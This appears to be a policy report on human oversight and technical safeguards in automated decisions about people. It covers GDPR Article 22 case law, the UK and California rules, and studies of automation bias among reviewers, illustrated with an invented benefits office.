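# Human Oversight and Technical Safeguards in Automated Decisions About People

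## Automated decisions and the people who check them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Public authorities and companies use them to settle claims for social benefits, shortlist job applicants, grant or refuse credit and sort patients by urgency. The software is fast, and each extra case costs little, but its mistakes can most affect people whose circumstances its designers did not consider. Many laws therefore require human oversight, in which people monitor the system, judge its outputs and can intervene. Regulators increasingly want technical safeguards as well, which are protections built into the software. The hard questions are how to combine the two, and whether the result protects people with unusual circumstances as well as it protects everyone else.

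Automated decisions do not require artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers systems that learn from data as well as systems that follow fixed rules, such as a formula that refuses everyone above an income limit.

### Deciding and advising

In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades based on each school's past results. The algorithm's output determined students' grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds fared worst. An external advisory group existed, but the EDPS points out that it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

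Decision support is formally different because software only recommends or scores, and a person decides. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017. It sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. An officer, who could disagree with the score, then chose between custody and a rehabilitation programme.

In practice, officers frequently followed the software's recommendation. The line between decision support and automated decision-making is therefore less firm than the definitions suggest, because if a person accepts whatever the software recommends, the outcome is the same as if no one had been involved. The researcher Ben Wagner has called such arrangements "quasi-automation". The EDPS does not go as far as classifying decision support as automated decision-making, but it advises organisations whose staff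 rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were fully automated. Courts and regulators have their own test for how much a person must contribute to count as legally involved.

The provider is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it on people. They are often different organisations, so the deployer, which answers to the public, may know little about how the software works. The reviewer is the person who checks outputs (some regulators say operator or overseer). An override occurs when a reviewer rejects or changes an output. The affected person is whoever the decision is about, called the data subject in data protection law.

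### In the loop and on the loop

A person in the loop must act on each decision before it can take effect, while a person on the loop watches a system that runs without them and steps in when needed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the difference as causal. The person in the loop is a "gate" because no decision comes out without their contribution. The person on the loop is a "switch" who can divert or stop a process that otherwise carries on. A rough test is whether cases pile up or decisions keep going out when the reviewer is off sick, since only a gate holds up the process.

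A system that needs a person's approval can look very similar on a screen to one that only lets a person veto. Baum and Laux place the boundary between the fifth and sixth steps of an older ten-step scale of automation. At the fifth step, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more increase in the computer's authority, but Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind because the person's silence now counts as approval.

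Being in the loop or on the loop does not guarantee that a person thinks about the decisions. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop even if they pay little attention, because the click is still required. A person on the loop who watches closely and finds nothing to correct has not affected the outcome, though they may have done the job perfectly.

Being on the loop also covers several different kinds of work. A reviewer may watch cases as they come through and stop a decision before it takes effect. Or they may read last week's decisions and change the system's settings, which helps only future applicants. Or they may set limits in advance on what the system is allowed to do. In the first kind, unlike the second, the reviewer can still correct the individual case, even after a delay. For example, an office may hold its letters until a batch check on Friday. The second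 kind is common where volume is high. Staff then check a sample of decisions, usually after those decisions have taken effect, and the EDPS warns that people outside the sample may live with errors that nobody notices.

One system can put the same person in several of these positions. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can only adjust the sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on the decision.

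Usage varies in the wider literature. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, tie the terms to risk, with a person in the loop where the stakes are medium or high and on the loop where they are low. They define a person in the loop as someone who gives real-time feedback to guide or correct outputs, which would include many people whom Baum and Laux place on the loop. Their low-risk example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and flags the ones it cannot handle. A person has to act on the flagged reports before anything happens, which makes that person a gate. They also use a third label, human in command, for people who keep ultimate authority over the system, such as a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the software's safety predictions. This label describes how much power the person has and is compatible with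 either position.

The causal version is more useful here, mainly because anyone can check it by looking at how the process runs. The risk-based version is advice about which arrangement to choose.

### Oversight and review

Regulators have begun to distinguish human oversight from human review, although in everyday speech "review" means any second look. Data protection authorities from around the world made this distinction in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). Under the resolution, human oversight happens throughout the decision process and includes human review, which happens after a decision and lets the affected person put their case.

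A reviewer who checks a decision before it takes effect may know less than one who reviews it afterward. Suppose software refuses a benefit because a bank record shows income that the applicant did not declare. A reviewer who checks the case before the letter goes out sees the same record and may well agree with the refusal. In a later review, the applicant can explain that the money was a loan from a sister, which the reviewer could not have learned from the file. But this review comes after the applicant has gone without the money, and in most systems it starts only if the applicant asks. The EDPS concentrates on oversight while the system is running, since that is when a person can still stop a bad decision from taking effect.

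Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for people on the loop who have the preparation and the means to intervene. In their view, someone who must approve each case is part of the process and cannot oversee it in that role. They allow that one person may hold both roles, but treat this as a conflict that designers have to manage. Their argument has force, because it is hard to stand back from a process that cannot continue without you. However, regulators use the term more broadly, to cover both the person who accepts or rejects recommendations and the person who watches from outside, and this report does the same.

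### Safeguards inside the software

A technical safeguard is a protection that the provider or deployer builds into the system, as opposed to something the organisation arranges around it, such as training, staffing or time. The main kinds are these, and the EDPS recommends the first five in one form or another:

- A scope limit halts the system when a case falls outside the conditions it can handle.
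- Deferral passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.
- A confidence score is the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right, and a confidence threshold turns that estimate into a rule, for instance that no case below 90% goes out unchecked.
- An explanation shows the reviewer which facts led to the output.
- Interface controls give the reviewer a workable way to override, and set what they see and in what order.
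- A log records inputs, outputs and the reviewer's actions, so that someone can later trace an error to its source.
- A bias test compares how often the system errs for different groups of people.
- Masking hides data that the system or the reviewer does not need, such as an applicant's religion.

These safeguards depend on one another. A system may detect that its result is very uncertain and still decide the case, because nobody built the step that hands it to a person. The EDPS makes this point about systems in general and uses welfare claims to illustrate the remedy. If the software encounters income records that conflict with the declared income, or hardship that no document proves, it should alert a person and, where necessary, transfer the case. This works only if enough staff are available to take the cases.

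### What "inclusive" means

There is no single definition of an inclusive AI system. Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2023) complained of the "paucity of a comprehensive definition" in *AI for All* and wrote their own. The best-known international texts use "inclusive" in ways that only partly overlap.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) uses "inclusive" to describe economic growth. The relevant principle asks for AI that reduces inequalities and advances the "inclusion of underrepresented populations". The OECD's explanatory page, *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being (Principle 1.1)*, adds a concern closer to individual decisions: AI systems could perpetuate existing biases and have a disparate impact on groups such as ethnic minorities, women, children, the elderly and people with little education. Human oversight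 appears under a separate principle, as a safeguard for rights.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses "inclusive" in at least two senses. People of every background should be able to take an active part throughout a system's life, and the benefits of the technology should reach everyone, with attention to the needs of language groups, people with disabilities and others at a disadvantage. UNESCO also applies the word to supervision, which it says should include "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals.

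Bano and colleagues emphasise participation. They define inclusion as proactively involving and representing the most relevant people with diverse attributes, both those whom a system affects and those who affect it, across data, process, system and governance. *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the same wording. Bano and colleagues contrast this definition with an earlier one by Fosch-Villaronga and Poulsen, who measure inclusion partly by how well the options a system offers match the individual user. Tools for applying these ideas are recent. *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* (2025) is, as far as its authors know, the first for assessing how inclusive an AI system is.

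Accessibility bodies consider automated decisions from the perspective of people who do not fit the norm. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a voluntary national standard on AI and people with disabilities. In its announcement, *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, the agency promises systems that are "accessible, inclusive, and fair", yet the standard does not define "inclusive". It does define "statistical discrimination", the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average in the data. The agency distinguishes this from ordinary data bias because proportional representation does not fix it. A group can be represented in proportion to its size and still be a small minority whose cases the model handles badly. The standard would therefore give people with disabilities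 a choice between an equivalent process without AI and one in which a person directly oversees and verifies the decision.

This report's working definition draws mostly on this last approach and extends it beyond disability. An inclusive AI system works for people who differ from the majority in its data or design, and those people can challenge its decisions. The two tests are how often the system is wrong about them and whether they can get a wrong decision changed. The definition omits much of what UNESCO and Bano and colleagues care about, especially who takes part in the design. Participation may well be the best way to build a system that passes both tests, but a diverse team can still build one that fails them, and its decisions affect applicants regardless of who designed it.

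### A benefits office

An invented example makes these ideas easier to handle. None of the figures comes from a real office.

Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 10,000 applications a month. Of these, 1,000 come from people with unusual records, such as several short jobs in one year, documents from another country, or irregular income. A decision is wrong if applying the rules correctly to the full facts would have led to a different one. The office gets 500 decisions wrong and does not know which ones.

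| Applicants | Number | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual records | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| All others | 9,000 | 350 | 3.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The office can correctly report that 95% of its decisions are right, but an applicant with an unusual record is almost four times as likely as one with an ordinary record to get a wrong decision. Most of the wrong decisions (350 of 500) still go to people with ordinary records, because there are so many more of them.

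The same arithmetic shows how statistical discrimination can arise without anyone intending it. A provider that aims only to reduce the total number of errors will put its effort into the majority, even when the training data contain both groups in their true proportions. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point among the 9,000 removes 90 wrong decisions, while removing 90 among the 1,000 requires a cut of nine points.

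The office also has 500 reviewer hours a month. If reviewers must approve every application, they have three minutes for each. If they look only at the 1,000 unusual records, they have half an hour for each, but the other 9,000 decisions go out unchecked.

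## When the law counts a person as involved

In the invented benefits office, reviewers must approve every application and have three minutes for each. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, forbids serious decisions by software alone unless an exception applies, so it matters to applicants whether the law treats the outcome as the reviewer's decision or the software's. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and the UK and California have more recently written their own definitions of human involvement.

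### Article 22(1) and its exceptions

Article 22(1) gives a person the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right therefore applies only if there is a decision, software alone produced it, and its effects meet that threshold.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the EU's Court of Justice reads the word broadly. The article expressly covers profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. A refusal of social benefits has a legal effect because it settles what the state owes the applicant. The GDPR's preamble gives automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. An unsuccessful job applicant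 has usually lost no legal right, but the result may matter to them just as much.

The EU's data protection authorities took the view in 2018 that Article 22(1) is a prohibition, even though it is worded as a right, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2023. A deployer can therefore break the rule even if nobody has objected. This helps people who are unlikely to object, for instance because they do not know that software decided their case.

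Article 22(2) allows decisions by software alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The benefits office would most likely need a law authorising its automated decisions, because a claim for benefits is not a contract and consent means little from someone who needs the money. An online lender might rely on the contract exception, but the authorities read "necessary" strictly, so the exception fails if a less intrusive method would work as well. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the affected person can ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

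### More than a token gesture

The word "solely" in Article 22(1) is the hardest to interpret. In February 2018 the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidelines on its meaning. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the central passage. A decision is based solely on automated processing if no person is involved in making it, but a deployer cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's profiles without actually influencing the result does not count. The authorities also expect the deployer's data protection impact assessment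 (a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned) to record how far people are involved, and at what stage.

In the guidelines' example of a decision outside Article 22, software produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before making the final decision. For a decision that Article 22 covers, the AEPD borrows the UK regulator's example of a factory that automatically monitors a worker's productivity and uses software to set the pay for each shift from that data.

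Many real arrangements fall between these two, and the AEPD describes one in a prison. When an inmate applies for parole, the report on the inmate includes a software prediction of the risk of reoffending. A prison officer handles the case but cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement does not make the decision less automated. The AEPD would also look at the person's training, their independence from pressure and whether they have the information and time to do the job.

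In the benefits office, the test would probably exclude a reviewer who sees only the word "refuse" and clicks to confirm it. A reviewer who opens the bank record, notices a one-off payment and asks the applicant about it would pass, even if they then agree with the software. The phrase about "actual influence" does not clearly cover a careful reviewer who finds nothing to change. The sensible reading is that the person must be able to affect the outcome and really consider whether to do so.

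### When a score is already the decision

The 2018 test applies to the person at the end of the process. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered an earlier step, the score on which that person relied.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the resulting scores. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the weight it gave to each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

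The Court rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing. Treating the score as the decision places the duties on the organisation that can explain it. A provider selling such scores therefore needs one of the three exceptions itself, and cannot rely on a clerk's involvement at the lender.

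The Court set no percentage above which reliance on a score counts as strong. In the AEPD's summary, the third party must base its decision on the score "in a decisive way". The same reasoning seems to apply to an office whose staff follow a score from their own software, but the Court did not have to decide that because the case involved two organisations. The EDPS's advice to treat heavily used recommendations as full automation is a cautious response to this uncertainty.

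### The Uber fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far came in August 2026. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took the complaints of 171 Uber drivers to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP had already fined Uber twice on other grounds over the same complaint: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

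The new decision concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. According to Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently.

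The AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, in the CNIL's words. It considered the effects significant because a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money from them. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and fined the company €824,990,000. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." By Rijo's calculation, the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

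Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. Uber added that few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports the denial differently, with Uber saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through software alone, which would suggest it once did.

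The figure of 126 matters more for the size of the fine than for whether Uber broke the rule, because Article 22 protects each person separately. It also leaves out the temporary suspensions and the other years. The argument that suspensions were brief is more relevant, because a court could decide that a very short one doesn't affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. But the AP evidently thought that losing even a few days' income can be serious for someone who lives on it.

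Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice of 8 October 2026 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. There is no final court ruling yet. Sterling also reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

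The AP found no human involvement at all, so it did not have to decide how much would have been enough. The case is a strong warning to companies that leave such decisions to software, but it is little help in judging whether the reviewer with three minutes per case is involved enough.

### Can a nominal reviewer avoid the rule?

Critics of Article 22 argue that the word "solely" makes the rule easy for deployers to avoid. If a company pays someone to click "approve" on each deactivation, a person has taken part and the decision is no longer solely automated. The critics are right on a literal reading, and the cheapest way to comply would then be to add a person who has no effect on the decisions.

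Under the regulators' 2018 test, such a person does not count as involved. At least one court has reached a similar conclusion. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on an earlier dispute between Uber and several drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court was not persuaded that their role had been much more than symbolic.

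This deals with the criticism in law, but enforcement is harder because a real review and a nominal one can leave the same record. In the benefits office, 95% of the software's decisions are right, so even perfect reviewers would approve 95% of them. Because a high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, an authority would have to look at what they saw, how long they took and whether they could have decided otherwise.

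The reply also does not address the effect of Article 22's single threshold. If a reviewer's involvement is just meaningful enough, the decision falls outside the article, and the affected person loses the article's right to human intervention. Other rights may still apply, including some under the EU AI Act. But an applicant with an unusual record could be worse off with a hurried reviewer, who counts in law but misses an error, than with no reviewer and a right to demand one.

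Recruitment is the subject of the authorities' joint enforcement action for 2027, one of a yearly series in which national authorities examine the same topic in parallel. This will give them an opportunity to look more closely at meaningful human involvement, which can differ between applicants for the same job. If an employer's software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the recruiter makes a real choice among those 20, but the other 380 are rejected without anyone considering the decision.

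### The UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since rewritten this part. Under Article 22A, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ..." in taking it. This puts the EU regulators' idea into the statute, so a deployer can no longer argue that any involvement is enough. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The law does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations specifying that certain kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

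At the same time, the UK relaxed the rule that depends on this definition. Organisations can now make most significant automated decisions without relying on one of the three EU exceptions, provided they inform people and let them contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

California's privacy regulations are more specific about the reviewer. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about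 loans, housing or jobs, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations do not cover public authorities, such as benefits offices.

| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the test | Regulators' guidelines on "solely" | Article 22A | Privacy regulations |
| What counts as involvement | Meaningful oversight by someone with authority and competence, who considers all relevant data | "Meaningful" involvement, taking account of profiling | Understanding the output, analysing it with other relevant information, and having authority to change the decision |
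| If nobody is involved | Prohibited unless one of three exceptions applies | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with duties such as notice and, in many cases, an opt-out |

Suppose a lender gives its reviewers three minutes and shows them only a score and a recommendation. In California, the reviewers would fail the requirement to analyse other relevant information, whatever authority their job description gives them. The EU test should give the same result, but it relies on a broader judgment about whether the oversight was meaningful. The UK test leaves the most room for argument. California's test is the easiest to check, but it does not expressly require that reviewers have enough time or be free from pressure. A business could also meet parts of it on paper with a training manual and a written power to override.

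### Has the Digital Omnibus changed Article 22?

As of December 2026, Article 22 has not changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, but the package is still going through the legislative process.

The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" such decisions with a statement that a decision "may be" based solely on automated processing only where one of the three exceptions applies. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objected to the shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The two wordings are logically close, since both allow automated decisions in the same three situations. But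 courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they have less reason to do so when a provision begins with permission.

The Commission's other proposed change, which could make more difference in practice, would let a company rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, a lender whose staff could assess applications would struggle to show that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, having those staff would no longer count against the lender.

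In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS (2026) called for the changes to be clarified so that they would be "meaningful and legally sound". Both bodies also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also had doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

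On 27 May, the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a later draft that restored the wording of a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions but kept part of the Commission's second change. According to its explanatory text, a company may leave a contract decision to software even if a person could have taken it, but should use the least intrusive automated method where several would work equally well. Both the Commission's proposal and the May draft keep the word "solely", so neither would settle how much a reviewer has to do.

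The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations on the final text can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

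## How well people correct automated advice

A reviewer who meets the legal tests has the power to change an outcome, but applicants also need that reviewer to override the software when it is wrong and follow it when it is right. Experiments with radiologists, bankers and personnel staff suggest that people often fail at both. The best contrary evidence comes from a Danish job portal, where recruiters chose a clearly more even mix of men and women than the software did.

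### How a reviewer misses an error

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, often starts with which evidence the reviewer looks at. Suppose the benefits software recommends refusing an applicant because of undeclared income of €900 a month. The reviewer opens the latest of three bank statements, sees a payment of €900 and approves the refusal. The other two would have shown that the payment came only once, but the reviewer never opens them because the first seems to confirm the recommendation. Time pressure makes this worse. The EDPS cites work on aviation by Cummings (2017), who noted that people tend not to look for contradictory information once they have accepted a computer's solution.

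Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first number a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. A reviewer who doubts the €900 may correct only part of the error, working down to €600 a month when starting from the three bank statements would have given an average of €300.

Reviewers also pay less attention when errors are rare. In the benefits office, 19 out of 20 decisions are right, so a careful reviewer usually finds nothing and has less and less reason to keep looking. In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes at length, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task". She pointed out that an organisation installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working.

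Better software can make people worse reviewers. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) summarises experiments in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of differing quality. Experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI, but with the higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports more direct evidence from a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements as they looked for breast cancer. When the AI wrongly gave no warning, the radiologists looked at fewer points and spent less time on them. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%.

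An attentive reviewer can also miss errors if they follow advice only when it fits what they already believe. A reviewer who thinks that people with foreign documents often hide income may accept a recommendation to refuse such a person at once, but check a recommendation to approve line by line. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reviews several studies of this selective reliance, including one of public officials who trusted recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. More time or attention would not help much, because the reviewer would spend it on the wrong files, and the remaining errors would fall mostly on the people they distrust.

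### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a reviewer rejects a correct output. The reviewer may have seen the software make an obvious mistake, or may believe that their own judgment of individual cases is more accurate than a formula. Most of the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed held some version of this belief, and they particularly doubted that AI could rate a job interview. Such confidence is sometimes justified, as when a benefits reviewer knows that a local employer always pays two months late and the software lacks that information. But reviewers can feel just as sure without such information.

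A count of what reviewers achieve has to include both the errors they miss and the errors they introduce. The software in the benefits office gets 500 decisions wrong each month and 9,500 right. If reviewers catch 30% of the wrong decisions, they correct 150 and leave 350. If they also change 1% of the right decisions into wrong ones, they add 95 errors. The office then ends the month with 445 wrong decisions, only 55 fewer than the software would have made by itself.

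Wrongly changing 1% of right decisions adds this many errors because there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one. Review reduces the total number of errors only if the share of errors that reviewers catch is more than 19 times the share of right decisions that they wrongly change. Reviewers who wrongly change 1% of right decisions must catch more than 19% of the errors, and at 1.6% even catching 30% is not enough.

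The total also doesn't show who benefits. Reviewers may spot mistakes more easily in familiar files and be quicker to doubt an approval when the paperwork looks unfamiliar. The table divides the same 150 corrections and 95 new errors unevenly.

| Applicants | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong after review | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual records | 150 | 15 | 34 | 169 | 16.9% |
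| All others | 350 | 135 | 61 | 276 | 3.1% |
| Total | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 | 4.5% |

In this version, review reduces the office's errors overall but raises the error rate for people with unusual records from 15% to 16.9%. A reviewer who helps on average is therefore not enough to make a system inclusive.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that reviewers help. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give the example of border control in the EU, where software analyses airline passenger records to pick out possible criminals and police officers review the results before deciding whom to investigate. One reason given for this review is that officers can counterbalance bias in the software.

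In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared what they require of people with research on how people behave. The policies rely on reviewers to notice and correct errors, but the research suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably. Legislators had made oversight a condition for using risky software without evidence that it worked.

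Green thinks such policies can cause harm as well as fail. A government agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for a system they did not choose. Green would therefore require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine the justification and the evidence.

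Corrêa and colleagues accept much of the criticism of oversight, and list overreliance, lack of time and lack of knowledge among the objections. They still conclude that, at least from a regulator's point of view, an extra safeguard seems preferable to none. Both positions can be right, as in the example of the benefits office. Dismissing the reviewers there would add 55 wrong decisions a month, so the office has some reason to keep them. But they correct far too few errors to justify buying software that makes 1,000 errors instead of 500.

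IBM's Watson for Oncology, sold as a system for recommending cancer treatments, sometimes recommended unsafe ones. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many doctors didn't have time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

### Twenty-seven radiologists

Mammograms are a good test of automation bias because researchers can compare each reading with a known answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

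The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct, but in fewer than 20% when it was wrong. Among radiologists with more than 15 years' experience on average, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. Experience gave them some protection, but they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

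Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced group gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten. Deferring to the system was reasonable given those beliefs, but the beliefs were mistaken. The ten correct suggestions at the start had probably encouraged them.

The experiment did not measure how well the same radiologists would have done without suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised their scores to about 80%, in which case the drop overstates the harm from wrong ones. The number of misleading images was also small. Still, almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the radiologists had far more chances to become suspicious than a reviewer in the benefits office, where errors are much rarer.

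### The European Commission's experiment

The largest experiment on whether reviewers prevent discrimination comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul and colleagues ran it in 2023 with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), gives further results.

They began by recruiting 528 members of the public to play the part of applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for doing a job. Each also played a lending game, in which an imaginary investment turned a loan of 100 units into 300 and the applicant chose how much to repay. On average, applicants got 61 sums right and repaid 108 units.

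The team then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced measured accuracy from about 92% to 84.5% in lending and from about 91% to 84.5% in hiring.

Finally, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The team randomly assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to use a fair model and 477 to use a generic one. The models graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. Professionals with a model knew which kind they had, and the team had warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did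 more sums or repaid more of the loan.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. Being a woman rather than a man raised an applicant's chance of selection by 4.2 percentage points, so a woman would win about 54% of contests against an otherwise identical man. Italians were 2.8 points less likely to win against Germans, though this could be due to chance. The evidence was clearer that professionals preferred applicants from their own country, by 3.5 points.

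The fair model removed the advantage for women. The generic model turned it into a disadvantage, according to the conference paper, although in the full report that reversal appears mainly among male professionals. The generic model also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians without AI. The fair model did not reduce German professionals' preference for Germans, even though nationality had been taken out of the software.

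These shifts are surprising because the professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. They followed the fair and generic models equally often. The advice probably still had an effect because the biases were small too. If people lean towards women by four points, advice needs to change only a few choices in every hundred to cancel or reverse that lean.

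Ignoring the advice also cost the professionals money. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the models recommended.

| Average result | No AI | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid by applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Units repaid by applicants the model recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums done by applicants the personnel staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
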